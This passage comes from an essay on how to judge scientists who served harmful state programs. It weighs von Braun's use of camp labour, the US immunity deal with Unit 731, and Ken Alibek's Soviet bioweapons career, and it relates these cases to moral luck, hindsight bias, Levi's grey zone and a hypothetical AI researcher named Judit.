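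By the time von Braun saw the prisoners, he had little power to help them, and complaining would have been dangerous. But he also did not want to quit, as Neufeld told Tedeschi in *How Much Did Wernher von Braun Know*. He kept working day and night even after the Gestapo held him for ten days in March 1944. Since he would have stayed anyway, fear explains little about his conduct.

The most damaging evidence is a letter von Braun wrote that August, which Stuhlinger and Neufeld (2003) reprint and argue over in *Wernher von Braun and Concentration Camp Labor*. A factory manager had suggested using skilled prisoners for extra technical work. Von Braun replied that he had immediately gone to the Buchenwald camp to find suitable men and had arranged their transfer with the commandant. He also asked for privileges, such as civilian clothes, for the French physicist Charles Sadron so that he would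 work more willingly.

Ernst Stuhlinger, von Braun's colleague and friend, recalled that von Braun actually intended to move the group to better conditions at his own research centre. Neufeld answers that the letter mentions only a workshop in the tunnels, and that a friend's memory after almost sixty years is weak evidence. He accepts that von Braun tried to help Sadron, who wrote in 1947 that von Braun had been almost generous to him. But a person who means well can still share responsibility for an organisation's crimes.

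Von Braun's part in the original decision to use prisoners is less clear. Neufeld places him outside the chain of command that made it. According to the University of Alabama in Huntsville, he chaired a staff meeting in August 1943 that recommended building the missiles underground with camp labour. That would make him more than a bystander, though less responsible than someone who ordered the use of prisoners.

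After the war, Wernher von Braun built rockets for the US Army and then for NASA, and he said very little in public about the prisoners. When a West German court asked him in 1969 to testify about the camp, he tried to avoid it, then denied any personal responsibility. The Gestapo no longer threatened him, so fear of it could not excuse his conduct after the war. He seems to deserve serious blame, reduced somewhat for what he did after his arrest and hardly at all for what he did before it. A court should at least have examined the Buchenwald transfer, as American judges examined the use of slave labour at Krupp.

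### Unit 731 and the scientists whom the victors wanted

In August 1947 an American tribunal at Nuremberg convicted 16 of 23 defendants in the trial of the German doctors and sentenced seven of them to death. The charges included freezing prisoners and infecting them with typhus. Ishii's doctors had also frozen prisoners' limbs and infected people with deadly diseases, but the United States gave them immunity in return for their results. According to an American document quoted in China Daily's *Devil's deal stole justice from dead*, the data's value to national security would "far outweigh" the value of prosecution. Ishii had asked for written immunity for himself and his associates and promised to reveal much more in return.

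American intelligence officers also kept the subject out of the main trial of Japanese leaders in Tokyo, according to the historian Jeanne Guillemin, whose book Mirsky reviews in *Hidden Atrocities*. *The United States and the Japanese Mengele* records that Ishii died at home in 1959, a wealthy man. Hisato Yoshimura, who had run the unit's frostbite research, became president of a medical university in Kyoto.

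The Soviet Union did try twelve Japanese servicemen, eight of them physicians or researchers, in the Siberian city of Khabarovsk in December 1949. Aurey (2017), in *The Nuremberg Doctors’ Trial*, reports that all twelve pleaded guilty and that the court sent them to labour camps for up to 25 years. One defendant testified that at least 600 people a year had died in the unit's experiments.

*The West's Dismissal of the Khabarovsk Trial as ‘Communist Propaganda’* (2004) concludes that the trial established the experiments beyond reasonable doubt and that its main findings have proved remarkably accurate. Western governments had dismissed the trial as propaganda. There were reasons to doubt it, since it had no international participants and a strong ideological tone, and every defendant pleaded guilty in a court in Stalin's Soviet Union.

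The Soviet government also wanted the unit's knowledge. Alibek and Handelman (1999) write in *Biohazard* that Soviet work on biological weapons changed direction after Soviet troops captured the unit's base and documents in 1945. The main difference between the two governments was that the Soviets had taken some of the staff prisoner, while the Americans had access to Ishii.

The US Army wanted the V-2 missile, so it brought Wernher von Braun and more than a hundred of his colleagues to America and classified their Nazi records. Arthur Rudolph, who had managed V-2 production in the underground factory, lived in the United States until 1984. By then he had retired and the government no longer needed him, and he left for Germany rather than fight a hearing over his citizenship.

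So whether a court tried a scientist is poor evidence of how guilty he was. This could matter even more for AI researchers, because a good one may know things that any victorious government would want. If Judit's director knows how to train the most powerful system in the world, a foreign state may offer him a laboratory and put a junior colleague on trial.

Immunity is sometimes defensible. South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission could grant amnesty to people who fully disclosed their political crimes under apartheid, and it did much of its work in public. The victims' families lost the chance of a conviction but often learned what had happened. The American deal with Ishii gave families neither a conviction nor an account of what had happened, because the government granted him immunity and kept his information secret. Devolder's *U.S. Complicity and Japan's Wartime Medical Atrocities*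 adds that Japan never tried the perpetrators, compensated the victims or apologised, and describes the United States as heavily complicit in this injustice.

### Alibek's late refusal

Alibek had a better excuse than von Braun for how he began. He was a newly qualified army doctor when he arrived at a secret plant in 1975. A KGB officer told him that a treaty banned biological weapons but the Americans were breaking it, and Alibek believed him. About four months later he tried to leave by having his father, a wounded veteran, ask the defence minister to transfer him. The minister refused, writing that the country could not spare him. Alibek felt trapped, but he admits that he then felt rather flattered.

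He stayed for seventeen years. He enjoyed the laboratory work, developed a more potent form of anthrax and became Biopreparat's youngest first deputy chief. In 1988 he met three colonels to work out how quickly the army could load missiles with anthrax for use against Western cities. He does not remember thinking about the millions of people such an attack would kill.

Alibek's belief that the Americans had the same weapons only partly explains this, because a secret weapon can't deter an enemy who doesn't know it exists, and he helped hide the program. He told PBS's *Avoiding Armageddon* that he had been "a strong supporter" of it. Apart from the refused transfer, little suggests that fear kept him there during these years.

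In December 1991 Alibek toured abandoned weapons sites in the United States and concluded that the American program no longer existed. According to Frontline's *Dr. Kanatjan Alibekov*, a Russian general had threatened to fire subordinates on the visit if they found no evidence of a program. Alibek refused to report what he had not seen. He resigned from the army and then from Biopreparat, although his chief called him a traitor and said he did not have permission to leave. Officials in newly independent Kazakhstan offered to make him a general if he ran a similar program there, but he declined. The police began watching his flat, and he escaped to America with his family in 1992.

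The Soviet Union had just collapsed, so refusing had become safer for Ken Alibek, though not safe. He then told American officials what he knew in about a year of interviews. They had promised him paid consulting work, which is a reason to check his claims, and some American scientists doubted his warnings about combined viruses. But his memoir includes much that reflects badly on him, and he describes his career as a betrayal of his oath as a doctor. Wernher von Braun's public accounts of his own past protected his reputation much better.

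Alibek therefore deserves considerable blame for his work in the 1980s and real credit for how he ended it. The credit doesn't cancel the blame, but it is a reason not to punish him, since punishment would discourage future defectors.

### Luck and hindsight

Nobody used Alibek's weapons in a war. If the Soviet Union had used them, he might be remembered as one of the worst killers in history, though he would have made the same choices. Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel called this moral luck. In one of Nagel's examples, two drivers are equally careless, but a child runs in front of only one of them. People blame that driver much more, even though neither driver controlled where the child was.

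A failed program makes its staff look better than they were. It is easier to think well of Heisenberg, for example, because Germany never built a bomb. A successful program can make a scientist look worse than they were if they had good reason to think it harmless.

It seems fairer to blame scientists for the risks they took than for the results. Suppose 1,000 teams each knowingly build a system with a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a million people, and one system does. If we judged by results, we would blame only the team that built it, even though all 1,000 took the same risk. That team does have an additional duty to help its victims and tell them the truth.

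Hindsight also distorts judgments about what people knew. In experiments published in 1988, Jonathan Baron and John Hershey found that people rated a surgeon's decision to operate as worse when they heard that the patient had died, even though the surgeon had the same information either way. Anyone judging a scientist can reduce this effect by going through the scientist's choices in order and asking what he or she could have known at each date. Von Braun took the army's money before Hitler came to power, so the forced labor in the rocket tunnels in 1943 is no reason to condemn that choice. He had seen the tunnels by August 1944, so his choices after that can be judged in light of them.

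The choices people face also depend on luck. Nagel observes that a concentration camp officer might have led a quiet and harmless life if the Nazis had never come to power. Judit in the democracy may never learn what she would have done under threat.

### Levi's grey zone

This is one reason people who never faced such threats should judge with restraint. Primo Levi, an Italian chemist, survived Auschwitz partly because the Germans put him to work in a factory laboratory. In *The Drowned and the Saved* (1986), he described a "grey zone" of prisoners who cooperated with the camp authorities, from minor officials who got extra soup to the squads whom the SS forced to burn the dead. He thought some of these prisoners did serious wrong, but he knew of no human court fit to judge them. He asked readers to suspend judgment altogether on the crematorium squads.

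Levi did not extend this to everyone who lived under the Nazis, and he called confusing murderers with their victims a moral disease. Sadron, a starving prisoner, would have been in the grey zone if he had accepted von Braun's offer. Von Braun had rank, a salary and powerful friends, so his position was not comparable. Judit would come close to the grey zone if the security service held her son, but not if she only stood to lose her flat.

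Neufeld, who judges von Braun severely, admits that people who have never lived in a police state find it hard to imagine the fear. This is a good reason to hesitate over how much to blame someone, but a weaker reason to doubt that he did wrong, because a historian who thinks "I might have done the same" can still conclude that it was wrong.

Refusing to judge anyone also wrongs the victims, because it treats their deaths as if no one were responsible, and it wrongs those who refused to take part. Sadron, a prisoner in the camp, bluntly turned down von Braun's offer of a better job, which might have saved his life. Al-Shahristani went back to his cell when Jafar agreed to work. We can't give these men the credit they are due unless we can say that refusing was the better choice. Hannah Arendt argued more broadly that if only those who were present could judge, courts and history would be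 impossible.

Levi himself was willing to judge a scientist. In *The Periodic Table* (1975), he describes exchanging letters with a German chemist who had supervised him at Auschwitz. The chemist, who had treated Levi politely and got him leather shoes, claimed to have known nothing about the killing. Levi thought him neither a villain nor a hero. But he believed that honest people who do nothing clear the way for those who build such camps, and he would forgive only someone who showed signs of repentance.

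A judge's own record can also make judgment difficult. While the Nuremberg court was trying the German doctors, American researchers were infecting Guatemalan prisoners with syphilis without their consent. Alibek found old reports suggesting that Soviet scientists had infected prisoners in the 1930s. The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that someone who has done the same thing may lose the right to condemn it, but that this doesn't make the accusation false. The American and Soviet courts were largely right about the defendants, even though they had reason to be ashamed of their own governments.

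### What Judit's judges can ask of her

People who judge Judit later can't fairly expect her to have known how the system would turn out, or to have acted as if she were free to resign. They can ask, as in the industrialists' trials, how much of her work the threats explain. If she campaigned to become director, for example, fear would hardly explain that.

Judges can also expect a scientist to have learned what she safely could about the people in danger, and to have helped them when she had little to lose. Von Braun apparently suffered nothing for requesting better treatment for Sadron, so he could perhaps have asked on behalf of more prisoners. Such small acts are easy to invent afterwards, so judges should look for evidence from someone other than the scientist's friends, such as Sadron's memoir in von Braun's case.

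Once a scientist is safe, she should stop the work and tell the whole truth about it, including the parts that make her look bad. She may reasonably ask for protection for her family first, as Alibek did. Asking for immunity before she will tell victims' families what happened, as Ishii did, is much harder to defend.

If she meets these standards, it would be unfair to punish her. Her judges might still keep her away from similar systems, and nobody should honour her for building one. The judges should also not treat her worse for confessing. Yoshio Shinozuka joined Unit 731 as a teenager, helped to breed its germs, and later spoke openly about what he had done. When he flew to Chicago in 1998, American officials turned him back as a suspected war criminal, although their government had protected his commander. A scientist who compared how the two men were treated would have good reason to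 keep quiet.
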